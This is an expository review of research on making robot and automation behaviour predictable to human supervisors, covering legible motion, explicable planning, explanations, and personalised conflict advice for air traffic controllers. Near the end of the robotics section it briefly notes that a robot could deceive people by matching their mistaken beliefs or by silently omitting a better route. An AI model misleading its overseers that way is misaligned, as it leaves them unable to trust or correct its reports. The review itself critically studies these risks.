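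The form of presentation made no significant difference, although people preferred the English text. Length and complexity made no significant difference either, but all the specifications were short, with 17 to 49 symbols. People who knew formal logic did somewhat better, but they were as confident when wrong as when right. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed such specifications were interpretable, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors. They suggest showing people examples of what the robots would do under each specification, but had not yet tested this.

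## Choosing behaviour that observers can predict

Supervisors usually see what a machine does but not the rules behind it. Engineers can therefore leave a controller in whatever form works best, even a large neural network, and focus on its behaviour. They can make the machine favour movements and plans that people expect, or ones that reveal its goal early. Both approaches usually make the machine somewhat less efficient, and both depend on a good estimate of what people expect.

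### Predictable and legible motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) separated two properties that roboticists had tended to treat as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the first part of the movement. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares the two with handwriting. People write a diary in their usual hand, as their friends would expect, but write more carefully when someone else has to read the result.

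Suppose a robot arm is about to pick up one of two bottles standing close together. Someone who knows it is reaching for the right-hand bottle expects its hand to move straight there. But the straight paths to the two bottles start out almost the same, so someone who doesn't know the goal has to wait until the hand is close. Swinging the hand out to the right first, away from the wrong bottle, would be unexpected but would make the goal clear much sooner.

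To plan such a movement, the robot needs a model of the observer's guesses. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people expect a robot to be efficient according to some cost $C$, such as the length of its path. When the hand has followed the path $\xi$ from its start $S$ to a point $Q$, the observer gives goal $G$ the probability

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S \to Q}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\exp\left(-C[\xi_{S \to Q}] - V_G(Q)\right)}{\exp\left(-V_G(S)\right)}\,P(G)$$

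where $V_G(Q)$ is the lowest possible cost of getting from $Q$ to $G$, $P(G)$ is how likely the observer thought that goal beforehand, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the cost is path length, the formula compares detours. For each goal, it adds the distance travelled so far to the shortest remaining distance and subtracts the straight line from the start. The goal with the smallest detour is the most probable, unless the observer favoured another one from the outset.

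In an invented example, the bottles are a metre in front of the hand, one 10 cm left of the midline and the other 10 cm right, and costs are measured in units of 10 cm. Halfway along the straight path to the right-hand bottle, the hand has made no detour for that bottle and only a 2 cm detour for the other, so the formula gives the right-hand bottle a probability of 55%. If the hand has instead moved to a point 50 cm forward and 30 cm right of the midline, the detours are about 12 and 22 cm, and the probability is 73%. The full path to the right-hand bottle through that point is about 12% longer than the straight one.

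The legibility score averages this probability over the whole movement:

$$L = \frac{\int_0^T w(t)\,p(t)\,dt}{\int_0^T w(t)\,dt}$$

Here $T$ is the duration of the movement, and $p(t)$ is the probability that the observer assigns to the robot's actual goal after watching until time $t$. The weight $w(t)$ decreases over time, for example in proportion to the time remaining, $T - t$, so early clarity counts most. The planner starts with the most predictable path and makes many small changes, each of which raises the score. In Dragan and Srinivasa's simulations, the path bulged further away from the wrong object as the planner continued. Animators deliberately exaggerate movements in this way, but the planner had no rule about exaggeration. With three objects in a row, the most legible path to the middle one was straight, because any bend would have suggested one of the others.

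With two goals and the cost function used in the simulations, the planner can always raise the score by making the bulge in the path larger. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore set an upper limit, $\beta$, on the path's cost.

### Tests with observers

In their first experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human arm. Each moved to one of two objects, either directly or along a more legible curve. Some participants imagined and drew the path they expected, then rated how well the video matched it on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated the direct path 0.8 points higher on average. Other participants stopped the video when they thought they knew the goal. They scored 6.75 with the legible path and 5.73 with the direct one on a measure that rewarded early correct answers, where random guessing would have scored 2.5. Both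 effects were small, each accounting for about 2% of the variation in people's responses.

HERB's direct path was no more predictable than its curved one. The researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object, and got five different answers. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another thought HERB would move one joint at a time. The formula requires a single measure of what observers consider efficient, and these five people did not share one.

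The second experiment tested seven limits on how roundabout the dot's path could be, with 297 usable responses. Legibility rose until $\beta$ reached 40 and then levelled off. The researchers had expected it to fall, but many viewers of the most roundabout path had stopped the video almost at once, so their answers could not show how legible the middle of the movement was. The researchers therefore had ninety new participants watch the whole first half before answering. These participants were more confident about the goal at $\beta = 40$ than at $\beta = 320$, where they were more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither object. The reported p-values are 0.45 for this difference in confidence and 0.28 for the human arm's predictability. Neither would be statistically significant, but the researchers treat both results as significant, so the p-values may be misprints.

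Legible motion seems most useful to people who have to act on what they infer. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) found that predictable and legible motion improved performance, trust and comfort when people worked with a robot on a physical task. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) reports that users in one study significantly preferred legible motion to predictable motion. A supervisor who set the goal already knows it, so they probably gain more from predictable motion. According to *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), researchers have hardly explored how legible motion affects the corrections people give a robot.

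### Choosing a plan close to the expected one

Task plans are harder to match to expectations than movements, because there is no general rule, such as "take the shortest path", for how people expect a robot to tidy a room. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, proposed that the robot choose the plan $\pi$ that minimises

$$\text{cost}(\pi) + \alpha \cdot \text{dist}(\pi, \pi_H)$$

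where $\pi_H$ is the plan that the person expects and $\alpha$ is the extra cost that the robot will accept to reduce the distance by one unit. Researchers call this explicable planning. Suppose a robot has three plans with costs of 10, 11 and 14, at distances of 5, 1 and 0 from the expected plan. The totals for three values of $\alpha$ are:

| Plan | Cost | Distance | Total, α = 0.1 | Total, α = 1 | Total, α = 4 |
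|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 5 | 10.5 | 15 | 30 |
| Second | 11 | 1 | 11.1 | 12 | 15 |
| Third | 14 | 0 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

The second plan is better than the first when $11 + \alpha < 10 + 5\alpha$, that is, when $\alpha$ is above 0.25. The third plan is best when $\alpha$ is above 3. One extra unit of cost removes most of the surprise, but removing the rest takes three more units.

The difficulty is estimating the plan that people expect. Zhang and colleagues avoided building that plan explicitly by using sample plans in which someone had labelled each action with the task it seemed to serve, or left it blank if it made no sense. They trained a statistical model to predict these labels, and the planner then looked for plans with few predicted blanks.

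Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, built a model of people's beliefs about a self-driving car in four steps:

1. Twenty licensed drivers answered eight questions, for example whether the car should signal before changing lanes. The researchers wrote the majority's answers into a second model of the car.
2. The planner worked out the cheapest plans according to this second model and treated them as the expected ones.
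3. It measured how far each of the car's real plans was from the nearest expected plan, by comparing their actions, the links between those actions and the situations they passed through.
4. The drivers marked each action in sample plans as expected or unexpected, and a regression learned how the three distances related to their marks.

Using several distances matters because a single distance may not distinguish two different plans. A car that changes lanes and then signals performs the same actions as one that signals first, so the distance between their sets of actions is zero. The planner can detect the difference only by comparing the situation after each step.

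Zhang and colleagues tested a robot that built towers from heavy and light blocks that looked identical. In one problem, the least-effort plan left the heavy block in place and stacked two light ones on top, while the explicable plan moved the heavy block, which took more effort. Thirteen people watched videos of both kinds of plan for eight problems. They could make sense of 97.3% of the actions in the explicable plans and 77.8% in the least-effort plans, and rated the explicable plans 9.65 out of 10 and the least-effort plans 6.92. The researchers chose problems in which the least-effort plan was likely to confuse people, so the results don't show how often such plans are confusing in general.

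Kulkarni and colleagues showed ten people plans for 13 driving problems. For every problem, they found more of the actions reasonable in the explicable plan than in the most efficient one. A test of a delivery robot with nine people gave similar results. The robot's most efficient plan was to carry a drink and an electronic device on the same tray, while its explicable plan was to make separate trips.

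These tests measured whether people could make sense of behaviour while they watched it or afterwards, which is easier than predicting it. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study could apply only one label, "building tower", so they could not show whether they knew what the robot would do next.

### When observers differ or the estimate is wrong

The drivers in Kulkarni and colleagues' survey disagreed on two of the eight questions. On one, 11 of the 20 drivers did not want the car to signal as soon as it began to swerve from the centre of its lane. The researchers left both questions out of the model, so it could not guide the car where drivers' expectations conflicted.

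Averaging people's expectations doesn't solve this. In the invented example, suppose a second observer expects the first plan, and the three plans are at distances of 0, 4 and 5 from what this person expects. The average distance across the two observers is then 2.5 for every plan, so the robot will choose the first plan however large $\alpha$ is, just as it would if it ignored expectations. The second observer expects that plan, but it is the one that surprises the first observer most.

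A wrong estimate can be worse than none. If only the second observer is present but the robot plans for the first with $\alpha = 4$, it chooses the plan that the second observer least expects, at a cost of 14 instead of 10. One answer is to match each supervisor's own way of solving the problem, which researchers have tried with air traffic controllers.

Many methods also assume that people are perfect planners. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), for instance, assumes that people expect plans that are optimal given their beliefs. A supervisor looking at a complicated map may expect a route that is merely good enough, or have no particular route in mind.

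### Explaining the surprising plan

The robot in the block-stacking test could have used its most efficient plan and told people which block was heavy. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) develops this alternative, in which the robot corrects the person's expectations instead of adapting to them. Its example is the Fetch robot, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before driving, or it may topple over. People who don't know this expect the robot to pick up a block, drive off and put the block down, and see no reason for the tuck. The robot can tell them one fact, that it must tuck in its arm before it moves.

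To find such an explanation, the planner starts with the person's beliefs about the task and tries correcting them one at a time, then in combination. It stops at the smallest set of corrections that makes the robot's plan optimal from the person's point of view. Telling the person everything would also work, but many of those facts would be irrelevant to the plan.

*Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) combines the two remedies. Its planner minimises the number of corrections plus $\alpha$ times the extra cost of the plan. A large $\alpha$ favours lower-cost plans that need more explanation, the reverse of its effect in Zhang and colleagues' formula. In one demonstration, a robot searches a collapsed building while a commander outside looks at an old map. Rubble has blocked the route the commander expects. The robot can clear rubble from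 another corridor and explain one change to the map, or go through a gap in a fallen wall and explain three. With ten differences between the robot's beliefs and the person's, finding the best combination took between 53 seconds and 93 minutes on six test problems.

A follow-up paper, also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), describes in detail a game the researchers used to test these explanations. Twenty-seven people played the commander and judged whether the robot's route was the best one. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement and lost 20 for a mistake and 5 for an explanation. Most people who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly. On average, the robot's lowest-cost plans had a cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections, compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one, and plans that matched the commander's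 map had a cost of 16 and needed none. These averages come from different sets of maps, so the true differences may be smaller or larger.

Even when the route was the best possible on their own map, players asked for an explanation in about a third of cases. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the penalties, which encouraged caution, and to the effort of working out the best route. The result also suggests that many players had not formed the expectation on which the planner relied. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) cites studies with maps like these as evidence that people find such explanations natural and effective, but 27 players judging routes are a narrow basis for that conclusion.

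In the invented example with $\alpha = 1$, the robot chooses the second plan, which totals 12. If an explanation could make the first plan fully expected, that plan's total would drop from 15 to 10, so explaining is worthwhile if it takes less than 2 units of the supervisor's time and attention. It can easily take more when the supervisor is busy or the radio link is poor, and Kulkarni and colleagues recommend explicable plans for those situations.

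### Using people's ratings as the fitness function

A search can also use human ratings in place of a computed fitness function, a method called interactive evolution. The computer shows a person several candidates, such as short films of a drone crossing a room, and the person scores them or picks favourites. The computer then breeds the next generation from the highest-rated ones. Richard Dawkins popularised the idea in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) with a program in which the user bred branching figures by choosing one offspring in each generation. Interactive evolution suits qualities that people recognise but cannot put into a formula, and looking predictable may be one of them.

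The main limit on interactive search is the rater's stamina. Each run of Jones and colleagues' kilobot search bred 25 trees for 200 generations, or 5,000 trees. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need almost 42 hours, and tired people rate carelessly. Interactive searches are therefore limited to small populations and few generations, and cover far fewer controllers than an automatic search can.

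Engineers can reduce the work by collecting a limited number of ratings and training a model to predict the rest. Kulkarni and colleagues did this for plans, using 159 rated examples to guide a search through many more. But the search favours plans with high predicted ratings, which may include some that people would dislike, so new raters have to check the results, as they did in that study.

After watching hundreds of candidates, raters also learn how the drone tends to fly, so they may find a movement predictable that would surprise a newcomer. Researchers could test predictability more directly by pausing each film, asking raters where the drone will go next, and using the share of correct answers as the fitness. This would tire the raters even faster.

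### Learned policies, passers-by and groups of robots

In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) tried to limit exaggerated motion to the situations that need it. They used a neural network that generates a movement by gradually removing noise from a random one, and trained it on 200 simulated demonstrations for each of two tasks, reaching with an arm and driving to a target. Without changing this network, they trained two small add-on networks, one on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and one on the most efficient fifth. The robot uses the legible style if another possible target lies within an elliptical zone around its route, and takes the efficient path otherwise.

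According to the abstract, this made the motion more legible in ambiguous scenes without losing efficiency in the others. However, the measure of legibility was the robot's distance from the wrong target, so a robot that wandered away from both targets would also score well, even though Dragan and Srinivasa's 90 participants became less confident when a path strayed too far.

Robots that are still learning present another problem, because their behaviour keeps changing. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine people who had watched such robots, then ran a study of 34 people. The interviewees speculated about the robot's goals, what it knew, how it made decisions and how it learned. The goal-inference formula covers only the robot's goals.

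People sometimes need to predict a robot's path rather than its goal. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, point out that someone who meets a robot in a corridor can already see which end it is heading for, but needs to know which side it will pass on. They had 45 people walk up and down a hallway, putting stickers on a pad at each end, while a robot came the other way. People walked more smoothly when the robot's motion signalled its passing side than when it signalled its destination, particularly if the robot adapted its choice of side as they approached. They also rated the robot as more competent and less demanding.

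In a second study, also with 45 people, legible motion helped participants walk smoothly even when they were distracted, although their ratings did not consistently reflect this. Goyal and colleagues represent inattention by dividing the costs in the inference formula by a number $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda$ to 3 in the bottle example lowers the observer's confidence from 73% to 58%. Under this model, a distracted supervisor needs a larger swing, or more time, to reach the same confidence.

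Much of the work on groups of robots still extends the definitions to cover them. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) applies them to teams, building on a method that rewards an agent for actions that make its objective clear. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) plans a robot's motion for several observers at once. People watching a swarm have to infer a shared purpose from many paths. *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics* (2026) cites earlier attempts to make that purpose readable at a glance from the robots' paths and collective behaviour. A display can also show the purpose, but it takes up some of the supervisor's attention.

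### What predictable behaviour costs, and when it is wrong

The extra effort needed to meet people's expectations varies widely. Zhang and colleagues write that meeting them lengthened a simulated rover's plans by about 10%, although the averages in their table work out at 6.5%. In six of Kulkarni and colleagues' 13 driving problems, the explicable plan took no more effort than the most efficient one. But the delivery robot had to make extra trips whenever there was a drink to carry, and the rescue robot's most expected plans took about three times as much effort as its most efficient ones. The extra effort depends mainly on how far people's beliefs about the task are from the truth.

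Legible motion can also reduce safety margins. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's simulations, the legible path passed closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect, because that route made the goal clearer.

Behaviour can be predictable and still be wrong. An experienced supervisor can predict where a drone that always turns too late will hit the wall. Observers' expectations can also be mistaken. A Fetch robot that did what an uninformed observer expected would drive off with its arm out and might fall over. Kulkarni and colleagues note that a robot could even deceive people by acting in line with their mistaken beliefs. A robot can also mislead people unintentionally. If the rescue robot keeps to corridors that the commander knows and never reports the gap in the fallen wall, its route will look sensible, and the commander may send a rescue team the long way round.

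## Matching advice to the way air traffic controllers solve problems

Air traffic controllers can usually solve a problem safely in several ways, and they differ in which they prefer. Researchers have therefore tested matching a machine's advice to the individual controller, with both working professionals and trainees.

### Keeping aircraft apart

En-route air traffic controllers manage traffic between airports. They have to keep any two aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. When two aircraft are on course to come closer than that, they are in conflict, and the controller tells one or both to change heading, speed or altitude.

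Suppose both aircraft stay at the same height. If $\mathbf{r}$ is the position of aircraft B as seen from aircraft A, and $\mathbf{v}$ is its velocity relative to A, the smallest distance between them will be

$$d = \frac{|r_x v_y - r_y v_x|}{|\mathbf{v}|}$$

In an invented example, A is flying east and B north, each at 480 knots and 40 nautical miles from the point where their paths cross. They will collide in five minutes, so $d$ is 0. If A immediately turns 15 degrees, it will pass B at a distance of 7.4 miles, behind B if it turns right and in front if it turns left. Turning B by 15 degrees either way instead gives the same distance. A 10-degree turn leaves 4.9 miles, which isn't quite enough. Slowing A to 400 knots would leave 5.1 miles, but aircraft at cruising height have little room to change speed.

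The safety rule allows all four 15-degree turns. An optimiser needs another criterion to choose between them, such as the shortest detour, and the controller may prefer a different criterion.

Delft University of Technology has developed a display for this task, the solution space diagram. When an air traffic controller clicks on an aircraft, a disc appears around it. Each point on the disc stands for a heading and a speed, given by the point's direction and distance from the centre. Coloured areas mark the combinations that would lead to a conflict, with one roughly triangular area for each nearby aircraft. A simpler version shows only a ring for the current speed, with red segments for conflicts less than two minutes away and yellow ones for conflicts two to five minutes away. The diagram shows which solutions are open without recommending one, and the controller drags the aircraft's heading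 line into a clear area.

### Why professionals resisted optimised advice

European planners wanted to triple airspace capacity between 2005 and 2020 without adding air traffic controllers, so they needed software to take over some of the problem-solving. *Strategic Conformance*, a doctoral thesis from Delft (Westin, 2017), reviews why earlier attempts met resistance. The software typically offered a single, mathematically optimal solution without showing how it was derived. Controllers tend to work by rules of thumb and stop at the first solution that is good enough, as Simon's account of satisficing would predict. In one simulation, they felt that the software sometimes worked against them when they were solving a conflict. Another researcher concluded that controllers rejected a conflict-detection tool during conflicts because it didn't reflect how they worked.

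These observations don't isolate the cause, because some of the rejected tools also gave false alarms or made poor predictions, which gave people good reason to ignore them whatever their style.

Designers had already tried to make advice more familiar. CORA, a European prototype, stored common strategies and offered a ranked list of solutions that most air traffic controllers would recognise. The controllers who tested it liked it overall, but they often checked whether a suggestion would really work, and spent a lot of time searching the list for one they preferred. Their preferences also depended on where they worked. Those in Lisbon tended to turn aircraft, while those in Malmö tended to change the aircraft's altitude.

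Westin and colleagues Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn therefore proposed matching advice to the individual controller instead of the group. They use the term "strategic conformance" for the match between a machine's way of solving a problem and the person's own. It covers both the solution, such as turning aircraft A behind aircraft B, and the apparent reason for it, such as A being slower. The reason is only apparent because the person sees the advice but has to guess the reasoning behind it.

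### Replaying people's own solutions

To test the idea, the researchers needed advice that was certain to match each person's style. No software could guarantee this, so they used recordings, a method they took from an earlier experiment in which people watched disguised replays of their own work. Those people were more willing to blame automation than themselves for the errors they saw, although the errors were their own.

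The test was part of MUFASA, a European research project on automation in air traffic control. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, gave an early report, and the thesis describes the study in full. The 16 participants came from the control centre at Shannon in Ireland. Twelve were working en-route air traffic controllers, three were trainees about to qualify, and one worked in a control tower. They had an average of 2.5 years' experience. The study took four weeks:

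1. In the first week, participants solved conflicts by hand in 16 two-minute traffic scenarios. There were really only four scenarios, each shown in four rotations with renamed waypoints to hide the repetition. Rotating the map leaves the geometry unchanged, so a solution to one version also works in the others.
2. Over the next two weeks, the researchers noted which aircraft each person had redirected, whether they had changed its heading or speed, and in which direction.
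3. They turned these solutions into advice. Half of the advice for each participant replayed the participant's own solution, and half used a colleague's different but workable solution to the same conflict.
4. In the final week, participants worked through the scenarios again with what they believed was an automated adviser. A suggested heading or speed appeared on the solution space diagram, and they had 15 seconds to accept or reject it. After each scenario they rated how far they agreed with the advice.

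Participants accepted 75.0% of the advice based on their own solutions and 56.6% of the advice based on a colleague's. They also agreed more with their own solutions and responded to them faster, in 4.9 seconds on average compared with 5.9. In interviews afterwards, they said they had not recognised the replays.

The difference of 18 percentage points is statistically significant, but the amount of data behind it is slightly unclear. The procedure describes 16 scenarios with advice per participant, which would make 256 pieces of advice, but the results include 512. Participants may have gone through the set twice, since the researchers also compared management by consent with management by exception. They found no difference between the two and combined the results. Participants could accept or reject the advice under both arrangements, which differed only if someone let the 15 seconds run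 out. This seldom happened.

The amount of traffic affected acceptance almost as much as conformance did. Participants accepted 74.6% of the advice in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones. Westin suspects that participants under time pressure did not always evaluate the advice fully, in which case a high acceptance rate may partly reflect haste.

The study is good evidence that people prefer advice in their own style, but it did not test optimised advice. The unfamiliar solutions came from colleagues, so the comparison was between two human styles. The controllers rejected 43% of their colleagues' workable solutions, although the researchers had told them that the advice would always solve the conflict. The researchers had also told them that it might not be the best solution and encouraged them to look for one they preferred, which probably raised the number of rejections.

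### Why people rejected their own solutions

Surprisingly, participants rejected a quarter of their own solutions. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015) examined whether this was because people solve the same conflict differently on different days, distrust advice from a machine, or could not see from the display why the advice made sense.

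Five experienced air traffic controllers and nine trainees from three Swedish control centres took part. The trainees had finished a year of basic training and were just starting on the job. Each participant solved the same conflict by hand four times, with the repeats mixed in among other scenarios. The two aircraft's paths crossed at right angles, as in the invented example, because this geometry does not favour any one solution.

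The researchers then tested whether the stated source of the advice affected the five experienced participants. They attributed the same advice to an air traffic controller in some runs and to automation in others. The participants accepted 19 of the 20 suggestions, so neither the source nor the style could make much difference to acceptance. On questionnaires, however, they rated the advice labelled as human slightly safer and more efficient, by 7% and 9% of the scale, and more like their own solutions, by 19%. They rated the advice labelled as automated riskier and harder to work with. These ratings come from very few people, who considered both sources about equally trustworthy on another questionnaire.

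Some of the experienced participants also admitted accepting advice they didn't agree with. One said they had followed every suggestion because they had no reason to distrust any of them.

The nine trainees tested the display with advice shown on either the simple ring or the full diagram with its triangular areas, and accepted 26 of 36 pieces of advice. They accepted 78% of the advice in their own style and 67% of the advice in a colleague's, a difference of two pieces. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2016) reports that the effect was not significant. The thesis still treats it as support for the Shannon result, though a difference this small would often arise by chance.

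Trainees found the full diagram more cluttered than the simple ring but much better at showing why a solution made sense. The choice of display made no difference to how often they accepted advice. They seemed to change speed more often with the full diagram, though three people accounted for most of the difference. A trainee's personal style may therefore depend partly on the display. The researchers had recorded each trainee's style on the simple ring, so advice based on that style may not have matched what the trainee would do with the full diagram.

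### How consistent people are

Personalised advice requires each controller to solve conflicts in a fairly consistent way, so that there is a style to match. Controllers must also differ from one another, since otherwise one system would suit them all.

How consistent the controllers were depends on what counts as the same solution. Only three of the 14 Swedish participants consistently turned the same aircraft to the right. Eleven were consistent by a broader definition, based on whether they sent the aircraft they moved first behind the other one or in front of it. Seven mostly sent it behind, four mostly sent it in front, and the other three did each twice. All five experienced participants were consistent by this definition. But someone choosing at random between two options four times would avoid an even split 62.5% of the time, so about nine of 14 people choosing at random would also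 have counted as consistent.

People did not reliably report their own habits either. Seven participants had consistently solved the conflict so that aircraft A passed behind aircraft B. When the researchers asked how they would prefer to solve it, nobody chose this solution and four people chose the reverse.

The thesis combines these results with the Shannon data and finds a similar pattern. People were fairly consistent about the general plan but not about details such as which way to turn or by how many degrees. This inconsistency could explain many of the rejected replays, since people might no longer choose a solution they had recorded weeks earlier. The researchers consider this plausible but also note that they may have matched the wrong feature of each person's style.

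### Personal, group and optimised advice

A second European project, MAHALO, replaced the replays with machine learning and finally included optimised advice. Westin, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, report simulations in Italy and Sweden. Each participant first solved 36 conflicts by hand, six scenarios repeated six times. Four to six weeks later, they supervised software that ran the traffic and suggested a new heading whenever two aircraft were in conflict. The researchers varied where the advice came from:

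- Personal advice followed the participant's own pattern of solutions. The researchers had meant to train a neural network for each person but did not have enough data, so they worked out the patterns themselves.
- Group advice came from a neural network trained on the solutions of many participants. It used images of the solution space diagram to predict which aircraft they would turn and by how much.
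- Optimised advice ignored people's solutions. It came from an existing algorithm that treats aircraft like electric charges, which repel one another while their destinations attract them. Reinforcement learning adjusted the algorithm's settings to keep aircraft apart with as little deviation from their routes as possible.

They also varied how transparent the advice was. Participants saw a line showing the suggested heading, the line with the solution space diagram, or both with a written explanation that gave the distance the two aircraft would keep. Each participant worked through all nine combinations of three kinds of advice and three levels of transparency in two scenarios. They could accept the suggested heading, adjust it by a few degrees or change it altogether. In Sweden they could also reject it and redirect the other aircraft.

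Thirty-six air traffic controllers completed the first stage, and the results rest on 32 of them, though published accounts disagree about how many took part. In *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, Bonelli, Borst and colleagues report 20 in the first simulation and 16 in the second. A project notice, MAHALO's *SIM2B data collection completed* (2022), confirms the 16 in Sweden. Westin and colleagues write that 34 took part and that they excluded two because of faulty data, which left 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. But their group networks learned from 720 solutions in Italy and 1,296 in the two countries together, which at 36 conflicts per person corresponds to exactly 20 and 36 people. Their figure of 34 probably leaves out two people who did not complete the main experiment, though they don't explain the difference.

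The results did not favour any one kind of advice. The table shows how far apart the optimised advice would have kept the aircraft in each test, and which advice participants agreed with.

| Test | Separation in optimised advice | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, aircraft converging at 68° | 6.6 miles | Optimised above personal and group |
| Italy, 134° | 7.7 miles | No overall difference |
| Sweden, 68° | 10.7 miles | Personal and optimised above group |
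| Sweden, 134° | 10.5 miles | Personal and group above optimised |

In the first Italian test, participants even rated the optimised advice as more like their own solutions than the personal advice was, and the difference was significant when they saw only the heading line. This casts doubt on how well the personal advice captured each participant's way of solving conflicts. It was based on six attempts at each conflict, and most participants had varied which aircraft they chose, which way they turned it and how much distance they left. The Shannon replays were at least solutions that the person had used.

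The optimised advice also differed between the two countries because the researchers had given the learning software different options to choose from. In Italy it came about 20 seconds into the scenario and suggested a turn of around 15 degrees. In Sweden it came after more than a minute and a half and left over 10 miles between the aircraft, about twice the usual minimum. When Swedish participants disliked the optimised advice, they were responding to one set of design choices, so their reaction is weak evidence about optimised advice in general.

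### The separation distance

The amount of space the advice left between the aircraft seems to have mattered most. In the invented example, a gap of 6.6 miles requires a turn of about 13 degrees, and a gap of 10.5 miles requires about 21. Both are safe, but a controller who usually leaves 7 miles may see the larger turn as a needless detour, while one who usually leaves 10 may find the smaller gap uncomfortably tight.

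For each test, the researchers calculated the average distance that each participant had left when solving conflicts by hand. They compared the half whose averages were closer to the distance in the optimised advice with the other half. The closer half generally responded better. In Italy's 134-degree test, when participants saw the written explanation, the typical person in the closer half left the suggested distance unchanged, while the typical person in the other half changed it by 2.6 miles. In the equivalent Swedish test, the changes were 1.1 and 3.2 miles.

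This analysis was exploratory, and each half had only nine people in Italy and seven in Sweden. Seven measures at three levels of transparency in four tests make 84 comparisons, of which about four would be significant by chance. Eleven were significant, and ten of those favoured the closer half. The exception was in Italy's 68-degree test, where the further half agreed more with the optimised advice when they saw only a line. The overall pattern is probably real, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

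It would also explain why transparency had no consistent benefit. Participants could see from the written explanation how much space the advice would leave, so they could more easily compare the advice with what they would have done. People whose preference was close to that distance responded as well as before or better, and the others tended to respond worse. Westin and colleagues conclude that an explanation should help people judge whether advice suits the situation, which will not necessarily make them accept advice more often. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the European Commission's summary of the project, adds that a good explanation of a poor algorithm ought to make people accept its advice less.

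### When acceptance is the wrong goal

A system that copies a controller's style will also copy their faults. A controller who habitually leaves too little room between aircraft, or sends them on long detours, will get advice that does the same, with a computer's apparent endorsement. Westin and colleagues conceded in 2015 that conformance does not indicate the quality of a decision. The thesis goes further and treats this as an ethical problem, because matching a controller's style can win their trust regardless of how well the system performs.

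The experiments could not measure this danger. In the Shannon study and its Swedish follow-ups, every suggestion solved the conflict and participants knew it would, so accepting one was never a mistake. Some experienced Swedish participants accepted suggestions they disagreed with, so a 95% acceptance rate is not necessarily evidence of agreement. A more informative trial would include some unsafe suggestions, half of them in the participant's own style, and test whether people caught fewer of those. If they did, conformance would make supervision worse when advice is unsafe, which is when supervision matters most.

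On the other hand, a plan's value depends on whether people use it, and people in these studies did reject workable advice. Where several solutions are equally safe and efficient, as with the four turns in the invented example, offering the one the person prefers does not make the advice worse. Much of the argument about conformance is about how often such ties occur in real traffic, which none of these experiments measured.

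Tailoring advice to each controller can also interfere with teamwork. Air traffic controllers hand aircraft over to one another, and it is easier to understand what the previous controller was doing if everyone works in a similar way. Advice can also steer people towards a particular solution. MAHALO's software always redirected one aircraft, though some participants preferred to turn both slightly. Checking the suggestions can add to the workload, as in the study that Bainbridge cited.

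### Combining conformance with explanation

MAHALO's researchers studied whether a machine should match its supervisor or explain itself, and recommended a combination of the two. Under the guidelines in *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), the system should look for the best solution and adjust it to the person's preferences where feasible, rather than simply imitate the person. Where its solution goes against those preferences, it should explain why the solution is better. The guidelines also recommend checking personalised systems against measures of overall performance, because a system that suits each individual could still make the traffic as a whole less efficient.

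This division of work makes sense because an explanation is most useful when the person and the machine disagree. An air traffic controller who would have turned aircraft A behind aircraft B anyway doesn't need a reason for it. *Human-interpretable Input for Machine Learning in Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2021) proposes using images of the solution space diagram to teach software a controller's style, and using the same diagram to show the controller which other solutions were open.

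But some of the guidelines go beyond the results. One is that people are more likely to accept personalised advice, though participants in Italy's 68-degree test tended to accept the optimised advice more readily. Another is that group advice has no added benefit, but Swedish participants preferred it to optimised advice in the 134-degree test. Cocchioni and colleagues also conclude that a system doesn't need to be transparent as long as it is "doing the right thing". A supervisor usually can't know in advance whether it is, and finding out is one of the main reasons to ask for an explanation.

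A related project, ARTIMATION, focused on explanations. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) describes its simulation with 11 professionals and 10 students. Participants saw a suggested solution on its own, with a heat map of other possible solutions, or with a step-by-step account based on the data. The professionals doubted that the visual explanations would improve their performance. They thought explanations would be more useful for planning than for urgent conflicts, when people generally want any solution that works.

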